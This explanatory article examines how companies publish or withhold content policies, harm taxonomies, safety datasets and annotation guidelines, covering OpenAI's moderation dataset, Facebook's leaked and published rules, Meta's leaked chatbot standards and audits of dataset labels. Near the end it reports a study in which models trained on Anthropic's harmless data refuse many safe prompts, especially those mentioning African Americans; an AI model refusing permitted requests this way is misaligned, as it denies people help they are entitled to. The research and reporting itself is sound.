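# Publishing Safety Datasets, Harm Taxonomies and Annotation Guidelines to Gather Outside Feedback on Content Policy

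## What is published when a company opens up its content policy?

A content policy is the set of rules on what users may post on a platform or what an AI system may produce. Companies also develop material for putting these rules into practice: categories of harmful content, instructions for the people who label examples, the labelled examples, and software trained on them. Some companies publish parts of this material so that researchers, advocacy groups and ordinary users can find fault with the policy and press for changes. The faults that outsiders can find depend largely on which parts a company publishes.

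### From rule to decision

Suppose that somebody posts a comment repeating an insult about a nationality. The content policy forbids hateful content, but that phrase alone will not settle what happens to the comment. A harm taxonomy divides the forbidden content into categories and subcategories, each with a definition. An annotation guideline tells annotators, the people who label items, what to do with awkward cases such as quotation. The items they label make up a safety dataset, which engineers use to train and test a classifier: a model that decides, or gives a score for, whether a new item falls into a category. Last comes enforcement. A program or a member of staff leaves the comment up, removes it, warns the user or closes the account, and may leave a moderation record, an entry with the action and the ground for it. (Some newer systems shorten the chain by giving a language model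 the policy itself as instructions, a "policy prompt", each time it classifies an item.)

The policy alone shows what the company forbids and, if the company keeps a history, when that changed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, include a changelog that goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets and Instagram posts. The prohibitions range from threats and weapons development to real-money gambling and academic dishonesty. Most are only a few words long, so a reader can't tell from the word "harassment" whether a cruel restaurant review breaks the rule.

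A taxonomy gives critics more to work with, because they can compare definitions and look for gaps, overlaps and circular wording. Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, did this with the public rules of six platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, and with human-rights and health sources. They objected, for example, to the definition of an identity attack used by Jigsaw, a unit of Google: "Negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity." Two annotators can read "negative" quite differently. But even a precise definition doesn't show how annotators decide borderline cases in practice.

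A company works out such cases in the annotation guidelines its human reviewers use, which Banko and colleagues describe as proprietary. Their own typology gives some idea of what these guidelines contain. Comparing a group of people to insects or filth counts as an identity attack, and so does calling for the group's exclusion. Attacking a religion as an institution does not count, nor does a group's own use of a reclaimed slur or a report of what somebody outside the conversation said. Readers who can see guidelines like these can dispute how a particular case is treated. The guidelines don't show whether annotators followed them, and annotators often disagree even when they try to.

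Readers need the labelled items to see what the annotators did. If the definition is published with the data, anyone can compare an item's label with it and object, but the definition is often missing. *HatePRISM* (2025) surveyed 38 papers presenting hate-speech datasets and found a clear definition of hate speech in 66% of them, and only three that referred to any platform's rules. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) covers 28 hate-speech datasets and found figures on inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label, for only 13. A dataset also does not show how common a kind of content is in real use unless its makers drew the items at random, which is seldom practical for rare harms.

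Outsiders can run a different sort of test on a classifier they can query, by sending in a sentence and reading the score. The sample output in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for developers, for a single frame of a war film, gives a score of 0.86 for violence, which is flagged "true", and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is flagged "false". The output does not show the cut-off that turns a score into a flag. A flag is also not a decision, since OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies and not as automatic blocks. Outsiders who want to probe a classifier systematically may also be unsure whether they are allowed to, because OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" but allow model evaluation and benchmarking.

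Documents about enforcement tend to describe procedure. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the means of detection (classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, comparison with digital fingerprints of known files, and user reports), the possible penalties and how to appeal. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the usual result is a warning or a blocked reply, and bans are rare. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context. The enforcement page doesn't give error rates, so users can learn how to appeal but not how often an appeal would be justified.

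### Counting the mistakes

To explain the terms used for error rates, suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments break a rule. A classifier flags 60 of the comments, and 40 of those break it.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 | 20 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 930 |

The 20 harmless comments that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 10 violations it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that were violations, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that were flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. This classifier gets 97% of the comments right, but one that never flagged anything would get 95%.

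A company can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. If it flags only items with very high scores, precision tends to rise and recall to fall. Precision matters to users whose posts are removed by mistake, while recall matters to people who are targets of abuse. A company that publishes only one of the two measures therefore leaves out information that one of these groups needs.

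Precision is the easier number to produce, because a company only has to recheck the items it acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company does this: reviewers label a sample of those items again, and in some cases two reviewers label each item and a third breaks ties. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported such figures globally for the first time. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced. Because that content ran to hundreds of billions of items, the bound would allow hundreds of millions of wrongful removals in three months.

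Recall is harder to measure, because somebody would have to look for violations among everything that stayed up. The closest measure in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) is prevalence, an estimate of how common violating content is on the platform. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, it was 0.15% to 0.16% in late 2025. Prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Precision and prevalence both depend on Meta's own labels under Meta's own rules. They can reveal sloppy enforcement but don't test whether a rule is good, so a precision figure is little use to a critic who thinks Meta defines nudity too broadly.

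### OpenAI's 2022 release

In August 2022 OpenAI launched an improved version of its moderation endpoint, a free service that returns category scores for text that developers send it. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced the endpoint together with a technical paper and a dataset. The paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), sets out five top-level categories of undesired content, three of which have levels of severity.

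| Category | Undesired | Not undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | S3: involves minors. S2: depicts acts that could be illegal in real life. S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic or contextualised content, such as sex education |
| Hateful (H) | H2: threatens or calls for violence. H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group identity. H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation for the sake of commentary |
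| Violence (V) | V2: extremely graphic violence. V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depiction in context |
| Self-harm (SH) | Graphic description of self-harm, or support for it | No separate level |
| Harassment (HR) | Content that may serve to torment or annoy individuals in real life, or that makes harassment likelier | No separate level |

The right-hand column may be the most valuable part of the scheme for a critic because it lists what the company intends to leave alone. A user whose medical text or news report was wrongly flagged therefore has something definite to cite. The levels also have a practical purpose, since Markov and colleagues report that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement during labelling. The classifier predicts only eight of the categories and levels: the five top-level categories and the most severe levels, S3, H2 and V2.

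Three invented sentences show how the scheme works. "Tuesday's health class will cover contraception" is S0, because it is sexual in topic but not undesired. "Northlanders are too lazy to hold down a job", about a made-up nationality, is a derogatory stereotype and so H1, which is undesired. "My grandfather used to say that Northlanders are lazy" is harder to label. Quoting somebody else points to H0.b, but the example in that definition is quotation in order to comment, and this speaker adds no comment. OpenAI's published definitions do not settle the label, so one annotator will see a family memory while another will choose H1, seeing a stereotype passed on with the grandfather as cover. Under the exception that Banko and colleagues wrote for reported speech, the sentence would at least not count as an identity attack.

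OpenAI's annotators presumably had instructions for such cases. Markov and colleagues describe regular sessions in which staff discussed ambiguous items and disputes between annotators and auditors, then added examples and sharper definitions to the instructions. They did not publish the instructions. Undesired items are so rare that annotators could agree with auditors on nearly every item and still miss most of the undesired ones (the problem with accuracy above). So for each category the auditors checked 10 items that annotators had labelled undesired and 10 to which the model gave a probability above 50%, and combined precision and recall into a single score. The procedure is careful, but outsiders have to take its results on trust because the paper gives no agreement figure for the items that OpenAI released.

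OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022) contains 1,680 items of text from language models and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its licence lets anyone copy, alter or sell it. Each item has up to eight yes-or-no labels, one for each thing the classifier predicts, and a missing label means that OpenAI does not know the answer. The file omits finer levels such as H0.b, so a quotation that an annotator excused under H0.b has the same "no" for hate as text unrelated to hate. A reader who wants to know how OpenAI applied its exception for quoted hate speech therefore has to search for quotations by hand.

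OpenAI withheld its production data, the text from customers' actual use that made up part of both the training and test material. Markov and colleagues cited privacy and legal reasons for withholding the production test set. I think few customers would dispute these reasons, but the loss to outsiders is considerable, and the paper's experiments give a measure of it.

The first loss is the mix of safe and unsafe items found in real traffic. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) counts 522 of the 1,680 items as unsafe, or 31%, whereas Markov and colleagues found that only 3.4% of items drawn randomly from OpenAI's traffic received any undesired label. Precision depends heavily on this mix. The imaginary classifier from before, which catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless items, would have a precision of about 94% on a set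 that is 31% unsafe, but about 57% on traffic with 3.4% violations.

The second loss is that outsiders could not have rebuilt OpenAI's classifier from public text. Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm when tested on production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples brought that to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production examples brought it to 0.621. The three scores for hate were 0.417, 0.551 and 0.843. Outsiders also cannot check how the classifier performs on the traffic for which OpenAI built it.

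Access to training data also helps explain a model's mistakes. The team noticed that the model could label the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate, and traced this to 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 of them undesired. An outsider with access only to the endpoint could have seen the strange score but not traced it to those examples.

Classifiers from different companies can be compared, but the results need careful interpretation. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's model with Perspective API, Jigsaw's tool for scoring toxic comments. OpenAI's model did better on OpenAI's test set (0.80 against 0.69 for hate), while Perspective did better on most of the categories in Jigsaw's data (0.75 against 0.61 for threats). The two companies define their labels differently. Perspective's "threat" label, for instance, leaves out graphic violence. Such scores therefore depend partly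 on whether the classifier's makers and the dataset's makers used the same definitions.

OpenAI said in its announcement that it hoped the dataset would spur further research, and Markov and colleagues hoped for "discussion and debate around the principles and values that underpin content moderation." Later research did use the dataset. *ShieldGemma* (2024) evaluated a family of moderation models on the test set, with the caveat that web text resembles neither user prompts nor chatbot responses, and *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) was still using it more than three years after its release. But a researcher who reports a score on the 1,680 items is accepting OpenAI's labels for that purpose, not debating the principles behind them.

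Markov and colleagues warned that much of their data came from a US-centric context and that they had designed the taxonomy to fit it. The line between S1 and S2 roughly follows what is illegal in the United States. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously evaluated performance on them. A reader in Lagos or Jakarta had good reason to ask whether the categories fit local speech, but could find little in the release to help answer the question.

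### The categories today

OpenAI now documents 13 categories for developers. The table compares the definitions in the 2022 dataset with those in the current guide from OpenAI.

| 2022 dataset | Today | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| sexual, sexual/minors | The same two | None in the wording |
| hate, hate/threatening | The same two | Hate aimed at non-protected groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment |
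| harassment | harassment, harassment/threatening | Covers any target, where the 2022 wording spoke of individuals |
| self-harm | self-harm, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions | Separate categories for a speaker's own intent and for encouragement or instructions |
| violence, violence/graphic | The same two | "Violence" covers depiction, where the 2022 dataset required promotion, glorification or celebration of suffering |
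| None | illicit, illicit/violent | New: advice or instructions for wrongdoing |

The last two categories were added in September 2024 with a new model, which also accepts images for six of the categories. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reported better results in 98% of the 40 languages tested. This partly addresses the concern about English, although the test was internal. The model still checks for sexual content involving minors only in text, but approved organisations can check images with a separate classifier.

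The change to "violence" brings neutral depictions into the category. A sober newspaper account of a battle would have been V0 in the 2022 paper, and it would also have passed under the dataset's wording because it does not glorify violence. Today's definition includes it, since it covers any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". That may be sensible for a tool whose users set their own policies, since the developer of a children's app might want to detect such an account. But the current short definitions omit the exceptions published earlier for neutral depiction and quoted hate speech, which leaves critics less detail to assess.

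The public test set is out of date. As of January 2025, OpenAI had not changed the repository since August 2022, yet its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still refers readers to it. That document gives a score for each of the 13 categories, but the released file has labels for only eight. The scores for the other five, such as 0.747 for "illicit" and 0.673 for instructions on self-harm, must rest on labels from elsewhere. Progress on the eight is also hard to interpret. The score for harassment rose from 0.619 in the 2022 paper to 0.832, while the score for hate fell from 0.797 to 0.790. If both sets of scores come from the same 1,680 items, OpenAI tested the newer model against labels that annotators had assigned under older definitions.

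The 13 categories don't cover everything in OpenAI's usage policies either. The 2022 announcement presented the endpoint's categories as content that OpenAI's content policy prohibited. The current usage policies also prohibit academic dishonesty, real-money gambling and political campaigning, none of which has its own moderation category. OpenAI has other ways to detect these uses, including reasoning models and human reviewers. But a student who wants to know how much help with an essay counts as academic dishonesty will find only the two-word term in the usage policies, and no category definition, labelled example or score for it in the moderation tools.

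## Why publish the rules, and what has happened when they stayed secret?

For most of the history of social media, companies told users in broad terms what they could not post and kept the detailed instructions secret. *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* (Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, 2023) lists the reasons. Staff feared for their safety. Companies were unsure how far they could properly coordinate with one another and did not want to reveal their internal "playbooks" to bad actors. Disclosing details of a user's account also seemed to intrude on that user's privacy.

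Some of these are poor reasons for hiding a rule. Feerst found that most moderation staff he interviewed wrote to users under pseudonyms because people had threatened or stalked them. That is a reason to withhold names, and privacy is a reason to withhold moderation records about identifiable people, but a company can publish its definition of nudity without exposing anyone. The risk of evasion is a better reason to hide a rule, because someone who knows exactly which wording reviewers remove can use different wording.

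Companies have other motives for secrecy. One is to avoid criticism, since any rule precise enough to apply will offend someone. Dave Willner, who once led Facebook's content policy team, told ProPublica, "All the rules are mildly upsetting." Another is to limit liability, because a written rule can later be used as evidence that a company meant to allow something. The rules may also have commercial value. In its early years, Facebook used moderation to compete with MySpace, then the leading social network.

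The three arguments for publication are that users learn what is allowed, experts can correct the rules, and smaller developers can reuse them instead of starting from nothing. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, gave the first two as the company's reasons in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018). She did not mention the third, but the problem it addresses was real. Badiei and colleagues quote a professional association as saying that moderators used to pass on what they knew through mentoring and "coffee-meet-ups".

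### The Facebook leaks of 2017

In May 2017 the Guardian described more than 100 of Facebook's internal training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. The Irish Times also ran the report, under the title *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*. The next month, ProPublica's *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) reported on the slides used to teach reviewers to recognise hate speech.

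One slide had a question about which of three groups Facebook protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. The protected traits were race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. Reviewers deleted an attack on a group only if every trait that defined the group was protected. A group with an unprotected trait was a "subset", and users had much more freedom to attack it.

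| Group | First trait | Second trait | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race (listed) | Sex (listed) | Yes |
| Black children | Race (listed) | Age (not listed) | No |
| Female drivers | Sex (listed) | Driving (not listed) | No |
| "Radicalized" Muslims | Religion (listed) | Radicalisation (not listed) | No |

The rule explained decisions that had looked arbitrary. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, wrote that people should "kill them all", referring to "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left the post up. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook removed the post and disabled her account for seven days. At the time, Facebook did not usually tell users which rule they had broken, and users could not appeal the removal of an individual post. Delgado therefore had no way to argue that the rule was wrong or that a reviewer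 had misapplied it.

Facebook made the exception because some subgroups, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive and its default was to allow speech, according to a person familiar with the decision. A critic who accepted that reasoning could still have pointed out that it gave a bad answer for black children and suggested adding age to the list. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected to the principle of treating all races and sexes alike, arguing that it would "protect the people who least need it". Bickert replied that Facebook needed policies for a global community whose members disagree about what is acceptable. A critic would need to see the detailed rule to make the first objection, but Citron's would apply to any policy that set out to protect every race equally, however well drafted.

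Other rules relied on fine distinctions. After many Syrians arrived in Europe, Facebook made migrants a "quasi-protected" group, which users could call "filthy" but not "filth". The rules on threats in the Guardian's documents made similar distinctions. Reviewers were to delete "Someone shoot Trump", because a head of state had special protection, but could leave up "I hope someone kills you". According to the documents, Facebook's reasoning was that people often use violent language to vent, so a threat is not credible until it becomes specific.

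Some of the rules that sounded worst had a defensible purpose. Facebook did not automatically delete photographs of non-sexual child abuse because, according to one slide, somebody might identify and rescue the child. Readers may still think the rule is mistaken, but it is easier to discuss when they know the reason for it. Secrecy hurt Facebook here because most people first learned of the rule from an exposé.

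Outsiders sometimes changed the secret rules. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after Norway's leading newspaper protested in an open letter on its front page. By the following year the internal guidelines allowed "newsworthy exceptions" for such images. But Kate Klonick, then a doctoral candidate at Yale who studied moderation, told ProPublica that Facebook had probably deleted the same photograph thousands of times before. She feared that celebrities and world leaders had disproportionate power to get rules changed. Leslie Mac, an activist, said, "If you get publicity, they clean it right up." Facebook had restored her account after a news article about her case.

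### Publication in April 2018

On 24 April 2018, Facebook published its enforcement guidelines. Lev-Ram (2018), in *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines*, reports that users had previously seen only a shorter, more broadly worded version. The new text was 27 pages long and covered more than 20 kinds of offence. For example, reviewers were to recognise imagery that celebrates violence by signs such as a caption expressing enjoyment of suffering or approval of the violence.

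The leaks may have prompted Facebook to publish its guidelines, but the evidence is circumstantial. Bickert told The Philadelphia Inquirer that discussions about sharing them had begun the previous autumn, a few months after the Guardian and ProPublica reports. She denied a link to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data. Facebook also faced pressure from regulators and from users who wanted appeals.

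Bickert wrote that the public standards now "closely mirror" the internal guidelines and that all reviewers used them. There is some reason to wonder how closely they match. By 2013 Willner had overseen a 15,000-word rulebook, while the 2018 public text had nearly 8,000 words, according to *Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post*. Facebook may have just edited it down. But the leaked material also included thousands of slides and pictures, and worked examples like these often decide borderline cases.

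Facebook was already getting expert feedback in private. Bickert wrote that her team sought outside advice every week and had convened more than 150 safety organisations while developing its policies on sexual exploitation. Publishing the rules also let people whom Facebook had not chosen comment on the actual wording. The company also promised a searchable archive of changes and public events in countries including Germany, India and the United States.

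The effect of publication alone is hard to measure. Facebook said that the update changed no policies, but on the same day it introduced appeals for posts removed as nudity, hate speech or graphic violence. Either publication or the appeals could have caused any later fall in wrongful removals. Some complaints were about enforcement rather than the wording of the rules. Zahra Billoo of the Council on American-Islamic Relations called the changes a "positive development" but said that at least a dozen white supremacist pages were still up, although Facebook's policy forbade hate speech.

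The commercial argument for secrecy looks weaker after this episode. A competitor could copy the 27 pages but would still need people to apply them, and Facebook had more than 7,500 doing so in over 40 languages.

### Meta's chatbot standards

Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, kept a later set of rules confidential even though it had already published one. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a confidential document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in an article that also ran as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Meta used the document, in effect an annotation guideline, to tell staff and contractors which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

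| Subject | Acceptable under the standards | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | "Romantic or sensual" conversation with a child; describing a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that black people are "dumber than white people" | Hate speech in general |
| False claims | An article saying that a living British royal has chlamydia, with a note that this is untrue | The same article without the note |
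| Violent images | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |

According to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That caveat is fair for a guideline that marks the outer limit of what a model may say, but it hardly justifies the first row. Global News reported an example in which the child was eight and shirtless, and the standards accepted "every inch of you is a masterpiece" as a reply.

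Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which already prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. If so, the people training the chatbots had instructions that contradicted the policy, and an outsider who read only the policy could not have known. Stone also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. The company declined to share the new version, so the public could not check what it contained.

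Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, said these rules differ from Facebook's older ones because a company whose own product writes something troubling is in a different position from a platform that lets a user post it. US law gives platforms broad immunity for what users post, but Douek said the legal answers for chatbots were not yet clear. Liability may therefore give an AI company a stronger motive for secrecy than a social network had in 2017. Willison (2025), in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, found the confidentiality understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best available descriptions of how these systems should behave.

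### The investigations

Secrecy gave Meta little protection once the document became public. On 15 August 2025, a day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded every draft and final version of the standards, evaluator guidelines, classifier specifications, and documents showing who decided to change the rules and when. Senator Markey wrote to Meta that it was "inexplicable" for such passages to have been in the document, even by mistake.

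Later that month 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, citing the leaked rules. One of them, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, explained why the document mattered more to him than a malfunctioning chatbot would have. An algorithm can "go astray" and engineers can fix it, he said, but here people running a company had adopted guidelines that authorised the behaviour (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*). A lawyer would see this as the risk of writing such rules down. Meta then updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers, and conversations about self-harm (The Decoder, 2025).

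The New Mexico lawsuit that Meta lost in 2026 predated the leak. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in December 2023, twenty months before the Reuters report, mainly over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. His office obtained internal messages about chatbots in discovery and made them public in January 2026. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters story, describes them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Two months later an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking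 and said the same messages showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users.

These messages complicate the argument that publication lets experts correct the rules. Some of Meta's own experts had seen the danger well before any journalist did, but they lacked the power to prevail. In a case like this, outside readers may help more by putting pressure on the company than by telling it something new.

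In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times in what it told the public about the risks of its platforms. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in all. On 6 August the judge ruled on a separate claim of public nuisance. First Judicial District Court, New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) includes a short finding that people interact with Meta's chatbots in a sexualised way. The judge cited an expert on child exploitation for this finding, not the leaked standards. The judge ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with the chatbots, according to KSL NewsRadio. Meta has said it will appeal, DW reports.

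Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, pending a new version. In October it brought parental supervision tools to its Meta AI app worldwide, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). The leak, the lawsuit and the pressure from Congress all preceded these changes, and it is hard to separate their effects.

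### OpenAI's partial disclosure

OpenAI published some of its instructions voluntarily, though it too faced criticism from users, who had complained since ChatGPT launched in late 2022 that its answers were politically biased. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), dated 16 February, it released "a portion" of its guidelines for the people who rated its models' answers, covering political and controversial topics. It argued that technology companies must be accountable for policies that "stand up to scrutiny". The guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and OpenAI described any bias that still emerged as a bug.

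*'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) describes some of the rules for ChatGPT. It should refuse to produce content that promotes hate or glorifies violence. It should provide an argument for using more fossil fuels if asked. It should not argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, but it can describe arguments made by historical people and movements.

Readers quickly used the guidelines as a standard for judging the product. Boucher (2023) set out to test the fossil-fuel example on ChatGPT and noticed that the document was dated July 2022, months before the chatbot's public release, though OpenAI had updated it in December. Boucher was also more interested in OpenAI's methods than in its statements of good intentions. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI writes a (vague) blog explaining how they plan to adjust ChatGPT* argued that ChatGPT had a clear political bias despite the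 rule, so either the training was failing or OpenAI was lying. Critics could not tell which from the rule alone, but they no longer had to guess what OpenAI claimed to want and could argue about whether its model did it.

OpenAI went further in May 2024 with the first draft of its Model Spec, a much broader statement of how its models should behave. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed it because outsiders could tell whether an odd reply was intended or a side effect of training. Researchers have since made such checks more systematic, and *SpecEval* (2025) addresses how to measure whether, and how closely, models follow their developers' published specifications.

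### What the selection hides

Companies may write better rules when they expect to publish them, but comparing Meta's 200 pages with OpenAI's short extract doesn't establish that. OpenAI chose which portion to release, and a rule against political favouritism is easy to defend. Nobody outside the company could compare it with the instructions OpenAI held back. A company that expects to publish its rules may also move awkward examples into another internal document, which would improve the public text without improving the model's training.

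Leaks have the opposite bias, because employees have little reason to leak a sensible rule about spam and few editors would print it. The Reuters article quoted perhaps a dozen examples from more than 200 pages, presumably among the most shocking, and the rest of the document may have been careful work. People outside a company also don't see the secret rules that prevented harm without causing a scandal, or the bad drafts that internal reviewers stopped. So we can't tell from these cases how often secret rules are bad, or whether secrecy makes them worse.

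Meta's standards show that a company can approve a rule after legal, policy and ethics review, then disown it as soon as an outsider asks about it. It is less certain that publishing the standards would have prevented the mistake, because Meta overruled some of its own safety staff.

Better evidence would have to include the ordinary rules. For instance, outsiders could judge a random sample of them without knowing which ones the company had published. Hawley's demand for every version of Meta's standards would produce part of this evidence, because a complete set of drafts would also show the bad rules that Meta's reviewers caught.

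## What errors have outsiders found in published labels, categories and test results?

A published dataset shows critics ordinary decisions, which leaked documents mostly leave out. Anyone with a copy can draw items at random, label them again and count the disagreements. People who have done so have found biased labels, plain mistakes and tests that a program can pass for the wrong reason. Publishers seldom seem to correct these errors. Corrected versions usually come from the people who found the errors, and other researchers often keep using the original.

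### Bias in hate-speech labels

The best-known audits concern African American English. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on the data learned this correlation and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, "offensive" as other tweets. In the same year Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English.

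These differences alone don't prove that the labels were wrong, since one set of tweets might have contained more abuse. But in an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. At least some of the original labels therefore probably came from misreading the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this work and a 2022 study by Sap and others. In the 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

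OpenAI found a related bias in its own classifier. An early version rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" to teach the model that neither an identity word nor an insult is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. The sentence counted as hateful if the subject was the name of a group, and as safe if it was "black blanket". This helped, but the model could still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her".

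The similar error with "all immigrants" came from training examples taken from HateCheck, a public suite of test sentences that Röttger and colleagues released in 2021. The sentences were imbalanced, which does little harm in a test but caused a fault in OpenAI's product when the company trained on them.

Dialect bias also affects newer systems. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research which found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, are on average about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English. Filters also remove a disproportionate amount of such text from the data companies first use to train their models.

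### Anthropic's "harmless" answers

Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset for training chatbots in 2022, and developers have used it to train more than 200 models. For the "harmless" part, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful answers. The crowdworkers then saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, and the other became the preferred answer. Anthropic chose not to define harm because it wanted varied examples.

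Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of these conversations, a random tenth. The preferred answer refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% of preferred answers were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

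Most of these errors come from developers treating "less harmful than the other answer" as "harmless", rather than from careless labelling. An annotator who saw two racist answers and preferred the milder one did what Anthropic asked. Relabelling under the same instructions would not fix the problem, because the annotators had no way to reject both answers.

To see what models learn from such data, the auditors trained three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. One of them, GPT-2 Large, refused almost nothing when trained on only the helpful part of the data. When trained on all of it, the model refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people.

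The auditors suspected that the model had learned to associate some groups with harm, since words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part. They removed every sample whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and trained again. GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, to 49%. Another model, Pythia, refused slightly more safe prompts than before. The identity terms therefore seem to explain part of the problem, though probably not all of it. The auditors did the labelling themselves and read each conversation only once, so they could not measure how often a second reader would have agreed with their labels.

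Chehbouni and colleagues don't mention any correction by Anthropic. They also surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing the dataset's original study, and half of these treated some loss of helpfulness as necessary for safety. The audit suggests that poor data may cause some of this loss.

### Using AI to find wrong labels

Few teams can reread a large dataset by hand, so many recent audits use language models to check the labels. *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of safety classifiers for businesses, used a "teacher" model to relabel training data and changed about 21% of the original labels. Most of the changes were to harmless items that annotators had marked as violations. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) reversed a label only when all three auditors agreed. Even with this stricter test, they reversed 14.7% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.4% in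 ToxicChat, two datasets that developers often use to test safety classifiers.

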